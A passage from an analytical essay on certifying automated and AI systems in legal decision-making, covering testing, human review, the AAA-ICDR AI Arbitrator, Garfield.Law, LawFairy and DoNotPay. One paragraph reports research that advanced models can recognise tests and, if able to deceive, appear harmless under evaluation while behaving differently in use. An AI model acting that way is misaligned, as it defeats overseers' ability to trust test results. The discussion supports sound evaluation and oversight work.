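Posner and Saran checked for contamination by giving GPT-5 the case materials and asking which study they came from. It failed to identify the study and several times wrongly named the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. This is reassuring, although a model might still benefit from training on a study it cannot identify. A certifier could keep its questions secret, but a rejected company would then have no way to show that the marking was unfair. Publishing each set of questions after its last use would mostly resolve this problem.

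The law can also change. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's damages cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the crash experiment. Software that kept applying the cap after that ruling would have been wrong, but a tester who reused the 2018 answers would still have passed it.

Updates to the model can have an equally large effect. GPT-4.1, which came out after GPT-4o, scored 50% in the crash case, compared with GPT-4o's 90%. It always chose the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. A company that switched to the newer model and relied on the old test result would not have known about the drop. The company may not have chosen the change, because a supplier can alter a model without changing its name. Yorke ran some comparisons five months apart under the same model name, and could not tell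 how much of the difference came from the set-up and how much from the passage of time.

Software can also get worse results without changing, if the mix of cases differs from the one it was tested on. Suppose a program is right in 99% of routine claims and 80% of complicated ones. If 5% of the test claims are complicated, it will be wrong about 2% of the time in testing, but if 30% of the live claims are complicated, it will be wrong nearly 7% of the time in use.

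Automation itself may cause such a shift. Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, argues that scholars pay too much attention to whether a computer would reach the same decisions as a judge, and too little to how people would respond to the computer. He cites a 1984 American law that limited judges' discretion in order to make sentences more equal. As an unexpected result, most defendants accepted plea deals to avoid a trial and a sentence under the new guidelines. If the heating agency started to answer claims within a day, pensioners who had never thought it worth applying might do so, and advisers would soon learn which phrases in a letter led to payment, so the agency could receive kinds of claims that the old files don't contain.

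Some advanced models can also recognise when they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a new model often suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless when tested and behave differently in use. Apollo wants outside testers to be able to examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

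In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) applies this concern to certification. The paper critiques a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, should refuse to break the law. Before deploying an agent for high-risk uses, especially in government, developers would have to show that it met a set standard of obedience to the law. Hernandez Delgado replies that a model can pass the standard tests and still fail in rare situations, sometimes after a minor change in the task's wording. There is also no agreed test of whether a model obeys the law. In one experiment the paper cites, eight models received 322 requests for help in violating the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90%. But the requests were blatant, and real misuse is often disguised.

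The critique concerns AI that might itself break the law, which is a different problem from misapplying the law to a claimant. It seems most relevant to agents that negotiate or file claims with little supervision. There is no obvious reason why a model that summarises pensioners' letters would behave well only in tests. The agency should probably worry more that the letters in its test were shorter and clearer than the ones it receives in January.

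### Retesting and proof

Hernandez Delgado still recommends many varied tests before release, along with monitoring afterwards and new tests whenever the agent gains tools or independence or moves to a different setting. These steps answer much of the objection about updates. Rerunning a test costs little, since software can answer 3,000 questions overnight. Writing new questions and having lawyers agree on the answers is expensive, and the certifier must do both whenever the law or the mix of cases changes.

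A certifier that allows retests needs a rule about failed attempts. Suppose the pass mark is no errors in 300 cases. A program that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company makes only trivial changes between attempts and the program takes the test 20 times, with new cases each time, the chance of at least one pass is about 63%. Most American states also let people retake the bar exam repeatedly, but a person usually studies between attempts. A certifier could reduce the problem by recording every attempt and requiring a longer test after each failure.

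Proving how a program behaves can avoid the need to test a sample of inputs. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, argues that testing a program from outside can cover only a small share of the possible inputs, so designers should build programs in a way that lets other people prove facts about how they behave. A tester might try the heating agency's software with incomes of £11,999, £12,000 and £12,001. A proof could establish that the software never refuses anyone on grounds of income if the income it receives is below the limit, whatever the other details of the claim, so that property would hold for rare kinds of claimant too.

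Kroll and colleagues also explain how an agency could prove that it had followed its own rules without publishing them. Before deciding any claims, the agency would publish a cryptographic commitment to its rules, which works like a sealed envelope that nobody can alter. Later, it could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that those rules produced a particular decision, without revealing them. If somebody had changed the rules after the commitment, the agency could not produce a valid proof for decisions made under the new ones. An overseer could still insist on reading the rules in confidence.

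A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do, not that the specification is a fair reading of the law or that the data are true. Even with a proof that Robodebt's software divided every income correctly, the debts would have been just as unlawful. The heating agency could prove that its software refuses a claimant only if the register lists another adult at the address, but the widow would still get no money.

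Proof is also much harder to apply to a language model's summary, because nobody can define exactly what makes a summary faithful to a letter. The agency could still prove something about the ordinary code around the model, such as that the system never issues a refusal before an officer has opened the original letter. (It could not prove that the officer had read it.)

Speed cameras show what can go wrong even when a device works as its certifier intended. In Britain, prosecutors can rely on a speed camera's record only if the government has granted type approval, which covers a model of camera that the authorities can then install at many sites. On some English roads the limit varies with the traffic, so the system needs the limit shown on the electronic signs as well as the car's speed.

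In December 2025 National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major A roads, announced that some of these systems had wrongly identified drivers as speeding. Because of a delay of about ten seconds between the cameras and the signs, a camera could measure a car's speed correctly but compare it with a limit that no longer matched the sign. National Highways has counted about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, fewer than two a day. A driver who received a notice days later would have struggled to prove what the sign had shown.

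The heating agency's new register link caused the same sort of fault, because the rules worked correctly on outdated information. Testing the camera alone would not reveal the delay, and an inspector who watched one site for a day would probably miss it. A tester could find it quickly by changing the limit just as a test car approached and comparing the camera's record with a film of the sign. Testers would have to repeat the test at each type of installation and whenever engineers changed the connection.

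## Whether reviewers correct the machine, and what a hearing adds

Testing software on its own leaves out the people who have to catch its mistakes. An officer signs every refusal at the heating agency, and a human arbitrator signs every award that the American Arbitration Association's software drafts. If these reviewers find most of the errors, a mediocre program does less harm and certifying it matters less. Otherwise, their signatures only give the false impression that someone has checked the decisions.

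### Missed errors and mistaken corrections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from the evidence then available that people could not provide the oversight required, and that requiring it gave agencies and suppliers a false sense of security. Green proposed what amounts to certification of the reviewer as well as the software. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to produce evidence that its oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

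A reviewer can miss an error, or can "correct" a result that was right. Let *e* be the share of the software's results that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Some invented figures show how the two kinds of mistake combine.

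| Software's results that are wrong | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct results the reviewer spoils | Decisions wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
| 5% | 80% | 3% | 3.85% |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 1.59% |

In the second row, the reviewer catches two errors in five, but the final decisions are still worse than the software's own. Review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, *d* has to be more than 19 times *f*. If it is wrong 1% of the time, *d* has to be more than 99 times *f*. Better software therefore makes human review harder to justify for the sake of accuracy.

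The two mistakes may not be equally harmful, though. The heating agency's officers see only refusals, so when they wrongly overturn one, the agency pays £300 to someone who does not qualify. That usually does less harm than leaving a poor pensioner without heating money, so the agency might reasonably accept several such payments for each wrong refusal its officers catch.

Some field evidence is more encouraging than Green's conclusion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gives child protection staff a risk score when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. For a time, a fault made it display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. They presumably noticed the errors because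 they also had the caller's account.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which gave a judge a risk report in some bail cases but not others, had a less clear result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that the recommendations did not measurably improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. Accuracy here meant predicting how a defendant would behave if released, which is a different skill from spotting a legal mistake in a draft.

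Michigan's fraud findings suggest that reviewers miss errors in data they share with the software. Findings that had gone to an investigator were reversed less often than those the computer made alone, but the agency still reversed 44% of the investigated findings that were not appealed. The investigators may have prevented many wrong findings, or they may have received stronger cases from the software. Either way, they missed nearly 10,000 wrong findings. Many of these relied on averaged wages, and an investigator who sees the same average as the software has little chance of noticing that it is wrong.

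The heating agency's officer is better placed than those investigators, because the widow's letter is in the file. The agency could make the officer read the letter and record who lives in the house before showing them the software's answer. This would take longer than just signing, but the officer would then have an opinion to compare with that answer.

### How the AI Arbitrator divides the work

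The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) opened the AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes in November 2025 and planned to extend it to other industries and types of case (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, the developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. It takes only cases argued on documents, so nobody has to decide whether a witness is telling the truth. Many commercial arbitrations, however, depend on live testimony and credibility, as KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) points out.

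The American Arbitration Association describes the process in some detail:

1. Each party submits a position statement, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries.
2. The software summarises the whole case, including the key issues and a timeline. The parties comment on this for the arbitrator.
3. The software prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit, and then analyses those issues. The arbitrator gives it feedback on the analyses.
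4. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, and signs and issues the award.

The parties' check on the summaries is probably the best safeguard in this process, since each party knows its own case and has money at stake. If the heating agency had shown the widow the summary of her letter, she would have seen that it left out her son's move. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, however, Meliniotis (2026) expects opposing parties to disagree over whether a short summary is fair, and pressure for speed to erode the safeguard. But a party does not need its opponent's agreement to point out that a summary omits its most important document.

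Meliniotis has a stronger argument about the arbitrator. In a building dispute, a summary makes some delays and notices look central and others marginal. An arbitrator who first reads about the case in that summary may find it hard to see the dispute any other way. Meliniotis argues that, with repeated use, the arbitrator turns from the author of the decision into its editor, or merely its publisher.

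The parties never see the software's analyses of the issues or its draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch an error of law at that stage. According to an FAQ published by ACR-GNY, a New York association for dispute resolution professionals, the arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting such errors. The arbitrator can catch a misread clause or a gap in the reasoning, but works from the same documents as the software and has no separate source of facts, unlike the staff in Allegheny County, who probably had one.

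The arbitrator may also share the software's bias. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that if past awards consistently favoured certain contract clauses, software trained on them may favour those clauses too. An arbitrator who has spent 20 years in construction law might see nothing odd in a draft that does this. Past awards are often confidential, so the losing party would struggle to show the pattern.

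The association advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper, and describes these figures as early results. However, AAA-ICDR (2025) had already given savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost in an information sheet issued almost four weeks before the launch, so the figures cannot have come from live cases. ACR-GNY attributes them to "early testing". In its account, the association gives no figure for how often arbitrators change a draft or how often a draft is wrong.

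A low rate of changes to the drafts would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators are inattentive. The advertised savings are a reason for some concern, because a good part of them would presumably disappear if arbitrators read every submission and reached a view before opening the draft.

A losing party may find it hard to prove that the arbitrator did little more than sign the award. In the Québec case, invented authorities exposed the arbitrator's reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, about a Canadian ruling that set aside an award for overreliance on AI, asks how anyone could detect overreliance without such obvious mistakes. Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reports that a party has asked a US court to set aside an AAA award, arguing that the arbitrator outsourced his role to AI.

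California was moving towards a ban on arbitrators delegating decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Under such a ban, it would be hard to prove that an arbitrator had delegated a decision. The AI Arbitrator's platform could make this easier by recording which documents the human arbitrator opened, for how long, and what they changed. It could then give that record to a court if a party challenges the award.

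### Software as a second reader

Chinese courts have used software to check judges' proposed decisions. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, by Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, describes how the software shows a judge similar past cases before a decision and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if the proposed outcome departs significantly from them. Senior judges used to do this checking, but that proved impractical and undermined the judge who had heard the case. The account of the warnings relies on a 2019 article, so the system may have changed.

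Such a warning could expose arbitrary differences between judges. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas mentions a study of randomly allocated American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. At least one of these judges was probably deciding many cases wrongly, and a warning might have prompted both to explain themselves.

But the software detects departures from past decisions, which are not the same as errors. When Terry Carney first ruled in Australia that averaged income could not prove a debt, he went against the agency's practice in a great many earlier cases. A system that had learned from those cases would have flagged his ruling as abnormal and passed the unlawful debts. It would also have passed the widow's refusal, which looked like hundreds of others. A judge who wants to avoid warnings therefore has a reason to follow past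 decisions even when they were wrong.

A more useful second reader would look for conflicts within a single case. It could compare the widow's letter with the register entry and alert the officer that, according to the letter, her son has moved out. Suppose the first program leaves an important fact out of 4% of its summaries, and the second misses one in ten of those omissions. If the two fail independently, only 0.4% of summaries reach the officer with an undetected omission. If both tend to fail on the same rambling or handwritten letters, the figure could be much closer to 4%.

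Chesterman and colleagues note that software decisions can also be rerun with slight variations to look for bias. An auditor could change "widowed" to "divorced" in 1,000 claims and see whether any results changed. This test would not work on a human officer, who would remember seeing the same claim before.

Chesterman and colleagues nonetheless conclude that AI regulating AI has much the same limits as industry self-regulation, and that politically accountable people must have ultimate oversight. This seems right for deciding what standard the software must meet, but less obviously so for finding a missing paragraph, which a second program might do better than an officer with 60 files to sign in a morning.

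### How fair people find a machine's decision

A claimant may care about more than whether the decision is correct. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how fair Americans find human and AI judges. In the first experiment, 1,710 people each read one story in which a man was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

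The researchers randomly varied three features of the story. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm. John either had a hearing or did not, and a hearing with the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision method was either a flowchart that anyone could follow or too complex to describe in simple terms. An understandable method in this sense shows how much each factor mattered, which is not the same as giving written reasons. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

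| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable method | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an understandable method together raised fairness ratings about as much as the use of an algorithm lowered them. People would therefore rate a machine with both features about as fair as a human judge with neither. But the two features raised the ratings of human judges by about as much, so a human judge with both would still rate more than half a point higher than a machine with both.

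The subject of the case affected fairness ratings more than the decision-maker did. In the first experiment, people who read about a human judge rated the refusal of bail about a point fairer than the refusal of a refund. The gap in ratings between human and machine was somewhat larger for sentencing than for the refund, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. The experiment therefore does not support the common idea that people object to machines mainly in cases that call for moral judgement.

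Chen and colleagues also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Doubts about its accuracy explained 29% of the gap, even though the bail story described both decision-makers as highly accurate. Doubts about thoroughness explained 27%, the belief that the algorithm understood John less well 12%, and the belief that he had less of a voice only 2%. These estimates depend on a strong assumption that cannot be tested with the data. If they are roughly right, publishing good evidence of accuracy, as a certifier could, might improve a machine's reputation more than making it seem sympathetic.

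In 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, the participants read about a stranger's loss, and roughly a fifth of them misremembered whether John had had a hearing. A pensioner who has lost her own heating money may judge differently. The widow's hearing before the tribunal is worth having partly because it can change the result, but the ratings do not measure that effect. An agency might gain 0.3 points by holding a hearing that had no effect on its software's decision.

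### A tested system or a person who answers

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the main arguments for a human decision-maker, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons. He concludes that none justifies a general right to one and proposes a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it rates at 20% risk go on to do what it predicted. Huq uses the term more broadly, to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

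The widow could hardly prove from her own file that the agency's system was badly calibrated. She would need results from thousands of claims, which a certifier or auditor could collect. Huq's right would therefore work best alongside advance testing or regular audits. The right would not be enough by itself, because a system can be well calibrated over 400,000 claims and still be wrong about her.

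Meliniotis takes the opposite view of adjudication, which means deciding disputes over rights. He argues that the state should enforce a decision only if a human is responsible for it and the courts can supervise the process. He expects AI to become more accurate than many human tribunals, but says even a correct machine decision would fail this test. In his view, when the state forces the loser to pay, someone must be able to take responsibility for the judgment and be criticized for it.

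Meliniotis applies this to businesses that agree in advance to accept an AI system's decision on a construction dispute. English law treats an arbitrator's authority as personal, so he doubts that a court would enforce the output as an award. He thinks the output is also unlikely to count as an expert's decision, because courts defer to experts as professionals who answer for their work.

Meliniotis accepts that the businesses' best argument is that they simply made a contract. Companies often agree to pay interest tied to the Bank of England's base rate, and nobody thinks the Bank is judging their dispute. He replies that the base rate is a public fact, whereas the AI system would be choosing between rival claims. He would let the courts enforce a settlement reached after the parties had seen the AI's answer, but not a promise, made before anyone knew the answer, to accept it.

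The distinction is clear, but it relies heavily on human responsibility, which can be limited in practice. Meliniotis acknowledges that decision-makers are rarely liable in damages and that parties can agree to let an arbitrator omit reasons. An arbitrator who issues an award without reasons may face little accountability beyond having to sign it and risk their reputation.

He is stricter than most about AI assistance. He would let software correct typing errors or help express a conclusion the decision-maker had already reached, but not summarise submissions, identify issues, weigh evidence or write the substance of the reasons. The AI Arbitrator does nearly all of this. The AAA agrees that AI lacks the professional responsibility of a human, but considers the arbitrator's review and signature enough. Meliniotis fears that once judges accept software as a partner in judging, they will struggle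 to explain why a human has to sign at all.

Tasioulas, a philosopher, also argues for human judges, on the grounds of explainability, answerability and reciprocity. By explainability he means that the legal reasons given for a decision should be what actually produced it. He describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and was usually right for the wrong reason. A language model that reaches a result and then writes plausible grounds for it may be doing something similar. (So may a human judge, but a judge can at least try to decide on the law.)

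A rules-based system largely avoids that problem, because its rules produce its results. Tasioulas thinks something would still be missing, because no one has considered the particular case and taken responsibility for the decision. One could reply that the people who designed and adopted the system answer for it. Tasioulas calls this point "vitally important", but argues that answering to everyone for a system's design is different from answering to one person for a decision about her. Reciprocity depends on a similar relationship, in which judge and litigant both reason about the same law and each recognises that the other can do so.

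Tasioulas leaves open how much accuracy we should give up for these values. They seem to matter most where the law calls for judgement, such as in deciding whether a carer who stays four nights a week lives with a pensioner. They matter much less where the only question is whether an income is above £12,000. They also do not justify the officer's routine signature, because an officer who has not opened the letter cannot explain the refusal or take responsibility for it. The widow then gets neither a well-tested decision nor one that someone can answer for. An appeal to someone who listens and can change the result comes much closer to what Tasioulas describes.

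England already has a modest example of this division of work. Meliniotis reports that in the online service for money claims, an algorithm sets the instalments when a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. This arrangement depends on people asking, however, and in Michigan most people with good grounds to appeal did not appeal.

### Testing the reviewers

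A certifier could test how well a group of reviewers works before anyone relies on them. For example, the heating agency might take 2,000 old refusals after investigators have rechecked them with fresh evidence and found 200 of them wrong. It would randomly divide its officers into three groups and give every group all 2,000 files. The first group would see the software's result and summary, as officers do now. The second would read the letter and record an answer before seeing the software's output, and the third would work without the software. The agency would record how many errors each group missed, how many correct refusals it reversed, and how long it spent on each file.

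If the first group caught only 20 of the 200 errors, the agency could not treat an officer's approval as a safeguard, and the software would have to be accurate enough without it. If the second group caught 150 and changed few correct results to wrong ones, a certifier could approve the software on condition that officers worked the way that group did. Officers may try harder in a trial than in routine work, so the agency should keep adding a few known errors to their cases after launch, and stop any wrongful refusals among them from reaching claimants.

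The AAA could run a similar trial with closed cases. Some arbitrators would receive a draft with a planted legal mistake, some a sound draft, and some only the documents. Experienced arbitrators would then grade all the awards without knowing which group each came from. For live cases, the association could publish how often the final award differs from the draft on who wins and on the amount.

Testing what a hearing adds requires people with something at stake. An agency could randomly offer refused claimants a phone call with an official who can change the decision, a call with software that has the same power, or the usual letter about how to appeal. It could then compare how many wrong refusals each method corrected and how fairly treated claimants felt, looking separately at those who still lost. If people who lost after speaking to an official felt more fairly treated than those who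 lost after speaking to equally accurate software, the official would be providing something that no certificate for the software could. If they felt no difference, the case for a human decision-maker would have to rest on the principles that Tasioulas and Meliniotis defend, which do not depend on how claimants feel.

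## What control of entry has done in AI legal services

People who need legal help wait or go without while a service is checked before launch. Supporters of certification think the protection justifies this. Maya Markovich, who speaks for companies that sell legal technology, thinks it usually doesn't. England and the United States restrict who may sell legal services in very different ways, and both have applied their restrictions to AI, which provides some evidence of what the restrictions protect and prevent.

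### Eight months of questions for Garfield.Law

Philip Young, a London litigator, got the idea for Garfield.Law from his brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because chasing them through the courts cost too much. Young and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, spent two years building and testing the system. The SRA questioned the firm for eight months before authorising it in spring 2025, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The firm needed authorisation because it runs court claims for its clients, and conducting litigation is a reserved activity.

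A user uploads an unpaid invoice and the contract, if there is one. The system checks whether the time limit for suing has passed and looks up company records to see whether the debtor is solvent. It then offers a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor disputes the bill, the system drafts a reply. It can then issue a claim, ask for judgment if the debtor doesn't respond, and prepare the papers for trial. Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a rules-based system has overall control and a language model works inside it.

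The SRA accepted several safeguards, which catch different mistakes. The ban on proposing case law stops the software from inventing authorities, but also from citing real ones. A creditor whose opponent has a solicitor may therefore face a precedent that the software cannot answer. This is probably a minor drawback in debt claims of up to £10,000, most of which depend on whether the creditor did the work and sent the bill. It would be much more serious in housing disrepair, which Young has named as a possible next step.

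Conventional firms face no such ban. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* mentions that Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, misled the High Court in 2026 by relying on search results from an AI system, and then referred itself to the SRA. The SRA could raise the risk of false authorities with Garfield.Law because a new firm needs permission to open, but Pinsent Masons already had permission when it began to use AI. Through control of entry, the SRA therefore examines new firms closely but largely misses established firms that adopt the same technology.

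The client must also approve every step. The plumber can spot a wrong job date or a missing part-payment in a letter, but he is unlikely to notice that a claim form names the wrong legal entity as the debtor or asks for interest at the wrong rate. A lawyer has to catch errors like these. Young told the Law Gazette that at launch he was personally checking everything the system produced, and that he planned to check only a sample, chosen by risk, once he trusted the results.

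Young told Thomas that a year later a lawyer was still checking every document the language model helped to write. Young also said that the lawyers rarely changed anything, and that the human check might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". But as with the AI Arbitrator's drafts, reviewers could be making few changes either because the drafts are good or because they aren't reading carefully. The firm could find out which by planting a few errors in the drafts.

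If all this fails, a client whose claim has been ruined can complain about the named solicitors and seek compensation through the firm's insurance. Most users of legal software do not have both options.

The debtor has less protection. The letter discloses that an AI system is involved, but the debtor approves nothing, and a court can enter a default judgment against anyone who ignores a mistaken claim. The SRA's announcement concentrates on clients and mentions no error rate or pass mark. In this respect the authorisation was more like the character and training requirements for a new solicitor than the task-by-task tests that Bonardi and Branting propose.

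### A trial in Wandsworth

In June 2026 Garfield.Law announced its first win at trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, had sued a hospitality business for £7,000 in unpaid fees. The judge heard the case for three hours at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May, and later awarded her the full amount and dismissed the defendant's counterclaim.

According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, the software did most of the paperwork, including the letter before the claim, the claim, the response to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. When Taquidir decided not to represent herself, Young asked the clerks at a barristers' chambers for names. Taquidir chose Dominic Li, a junior barrister, who made the oral submissions and handled the cross-examination. The defendant had solicitors and a barrister.

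Reports differ on whether a lawyer supervised the earlier work. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, says no lawyer did. That is hard to reconcile with Young's statement in April that lawyers were checking every document created with the language model before it went out. Unless the firm made an exception, a lawyer had read at least some of Taquidir's papers before the other side saw them.

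The case depended on whether the parties had made an oral agreement and on what terms, which comes down largely to whom the judge believes. Li called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". The win is therefore partly due to him, and perhaps partly to Taquidir telling the truth. One side had to win, and without a published judgment nobody can see what the judge thought of the documents. Young takes the lack of comment on them as a compliment. It at least suggests they had no glaring defects, since opposing solicitors had every reason to point any out.

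The price is better evidence. Taquidir paid around £400 in AI fees to get to trial, according to Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, and Young says she could not have afforded lawyers to do the same work. The £400 does not appear to include Li's fee. The firm reports that users have started more than 600 claims and that it has "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000, mostly without a trial. "Resolved" could include cases in which a creditor accepted half the debt, so the figure is an upper limit on what users received.

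### LawFairy's traceable rules

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which assesses whether people qualify for British visas, settlement and citizenship. In England anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, but immigration advice is an exception, so the firm needed some form of permission even though it does not go to court.

LawFairy's software is rules-based. The firm's founder, Raj Panasar, a former partner at Hogan Lovells, taught himself to code and wrote the immigration rules into it. A user or lawyer can trace each result to the rule that produced it, as Panasar explains in Artificial Lawyer's *LawFairy ‘Technology-Only Law Firm’ Gets Regulatory Approval* (2026). Generative AI helps with the interface but makes no decisions. Panasar told the Law Gazette that AI which generates likely answers from patterns is "fundamentally unsuitable for regulated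 legal work". The SRA evidently disagrees, since it authorised Garfield.Law nine months earlier.

Traceable reasoning helps both the lawyer who checks the rules before launch and the solicitor who looks for the mistake after a refusal. In Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar says traceability was the key to persuading the SRA and the firm's insurers.

Panasar also claimed that thousands of tests of the system by lawyers and others had made continuing supervision unnecessary, which is less convincing. Those tests show that the software applied the law correctly as it stood then, but Panasar himself describes immigration law as fast-moving, with large recent changes to salary thresholds and settlement periods. If he missed one amendment, the software would give the same wrong answer to everyone the amendment affected, even though its reasoning would be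 clearly recorded. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warns of a subtler failure, in which the facts fall under an exception or a discretion that nobody wrote into the software's rules.

LawFairy says that it flags questions of judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible, for a human. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes its first completed consumer case. A Swiss man came to the firm after his human immigration adviser had made an expensive mistake by preparing an application under the wrong visa category. For £149, the software identified the right category and explained why. A solicitor at another firm then found further unresolved problems and took the application to approval in September 2026. LawFairy chose which case to publicise, and this one still needed a lawyer's work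 after the software had finished.

When that case became public in November, nine months after LawFairy's authorisation, the consumer service was still at an early stage and LawFairy was still testing the process. By then, the delay was not due to a lack of permission.

### English services that need no approval

A company can give AI legal advice in England without being regulated by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reports that in late 2026 the government named Valla, amicable, Contend and LawFairy as examples of AI improving access to justice, and that all except LawFairy were unregulated. Valla deals with employment disputes, amicable helps couples divorce, and Contend's assistant explains people's rights and helps them prepare legal documents.

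Advice on its own is not a reserved activity, so the scrutiny a service receives does not depend on the risk to the customer. A freelancer sending a letter about a £30 debt uses a service that the SRA examined for eight months. An employee with a year's pay at stake and a short deadline for claiming may get advice on whether to challenge a dismissal from a service that no regulator has examined.

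Nothing in the public record shows that the unregulated services give worse advice, and some may well give better advice than the local solicitor the customer could not afford. amicable is voluntarily setting up a regulated law firm, so authorisation must have some commercial value to it, whether as a route into reserved work or as reassurance for customers. Control of entry can therefore influence companies that are not required to submit to it, although it is less likely to attract a company that knows its product is poor.

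### DoNotPay and the evidence it did not have

The best-known failure in this market was DoNotPay, an American company that Joshua Browder started in 2015 as a free chatbot for challenging parking tickets. Within about a year, he claimed that it had won 160,000 challenges in London and New York. The company later sold subscriptions to a much wider range of help under the slogan "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and quickly produce valid legal documents.

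In January 2023 Browder announced that the software would listen to a traffic court hearing and tell the defendant what to say through an earpiece. State bar officials objected, and Browder said that one had raised the possibility of six months in jail. The threat led him to call off the experiment within weeks. Officials could make it without knowing whether the software was any good. It applied only to the courtroom plan, and the subscriptions stayed on sale.

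A small Chicago law firm, MillerKing, sued DoNotPay for practising law without a licence and for false advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it. The ruling closed off one of the more promising routes to review after the fact, since competitors often have the knowledge to recognise bad legal work and the money to sue.

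The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced its own case against DoNotPay in September 2024. In its complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of the legal features. DoNotPay promised that one feature would find hundreds of possible legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address, but the FTC alleged that it did not work.

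DoNotPay settled, and the final order of February 2025 required it to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service, and stop claiming to perform like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. A customer from 2021 therefore waited about four years for the warning. Anyone who had filed a bad document in the meantime had probably already suffered any harm it would cause.

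Certification would have caught this lack of testing sooner, because a certifier who asked for the test results on the first day would have found that there were none. Neither existing form of entry control would have caught it. In America the test is whether the provider has a lawyer's licence, so a company without one would have been in the same position as DoNotPay even if its test results were excellent. In England most of the service would have faced no entry control, since filling in forms and advising on parking fines are not generally reserved activities.

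However, a certifier applying the same standard in 2015 might have kept the parking chatbot off the market, and if even half of Browder's figure is right, many thousands of people would have paid fines they did not owe. Parking appeals, unlike lawsuits for assault, are also nearly ideal for review after the fact, because the user learns the result within weeks and can lose little more than the fine. It would have made sense to let the chatbot launch without certification and to require evidence when the company moved on to lawsuits.

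The FTC's order does something like this for advertising. DoNotPay may sell its software, but it must hold evidence before it compares the software with a lawyer. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, supported the case but wrote a separate statement because he did not want it to serve as a defence of lawyers' monopoly. In his view, the company was wrong to make claims without evidence, but a program that really could replace a lawyer would be welcome competition. This approach takes account of the product's quality in a way that the licensing laws do not. However, a company can avoid the duty to hold evidence by promising less. If DoNotPay had advertised the same untested documents modestly, the FTC would have had a much weaker case.

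### Chatbots and the licensing laws in 2026

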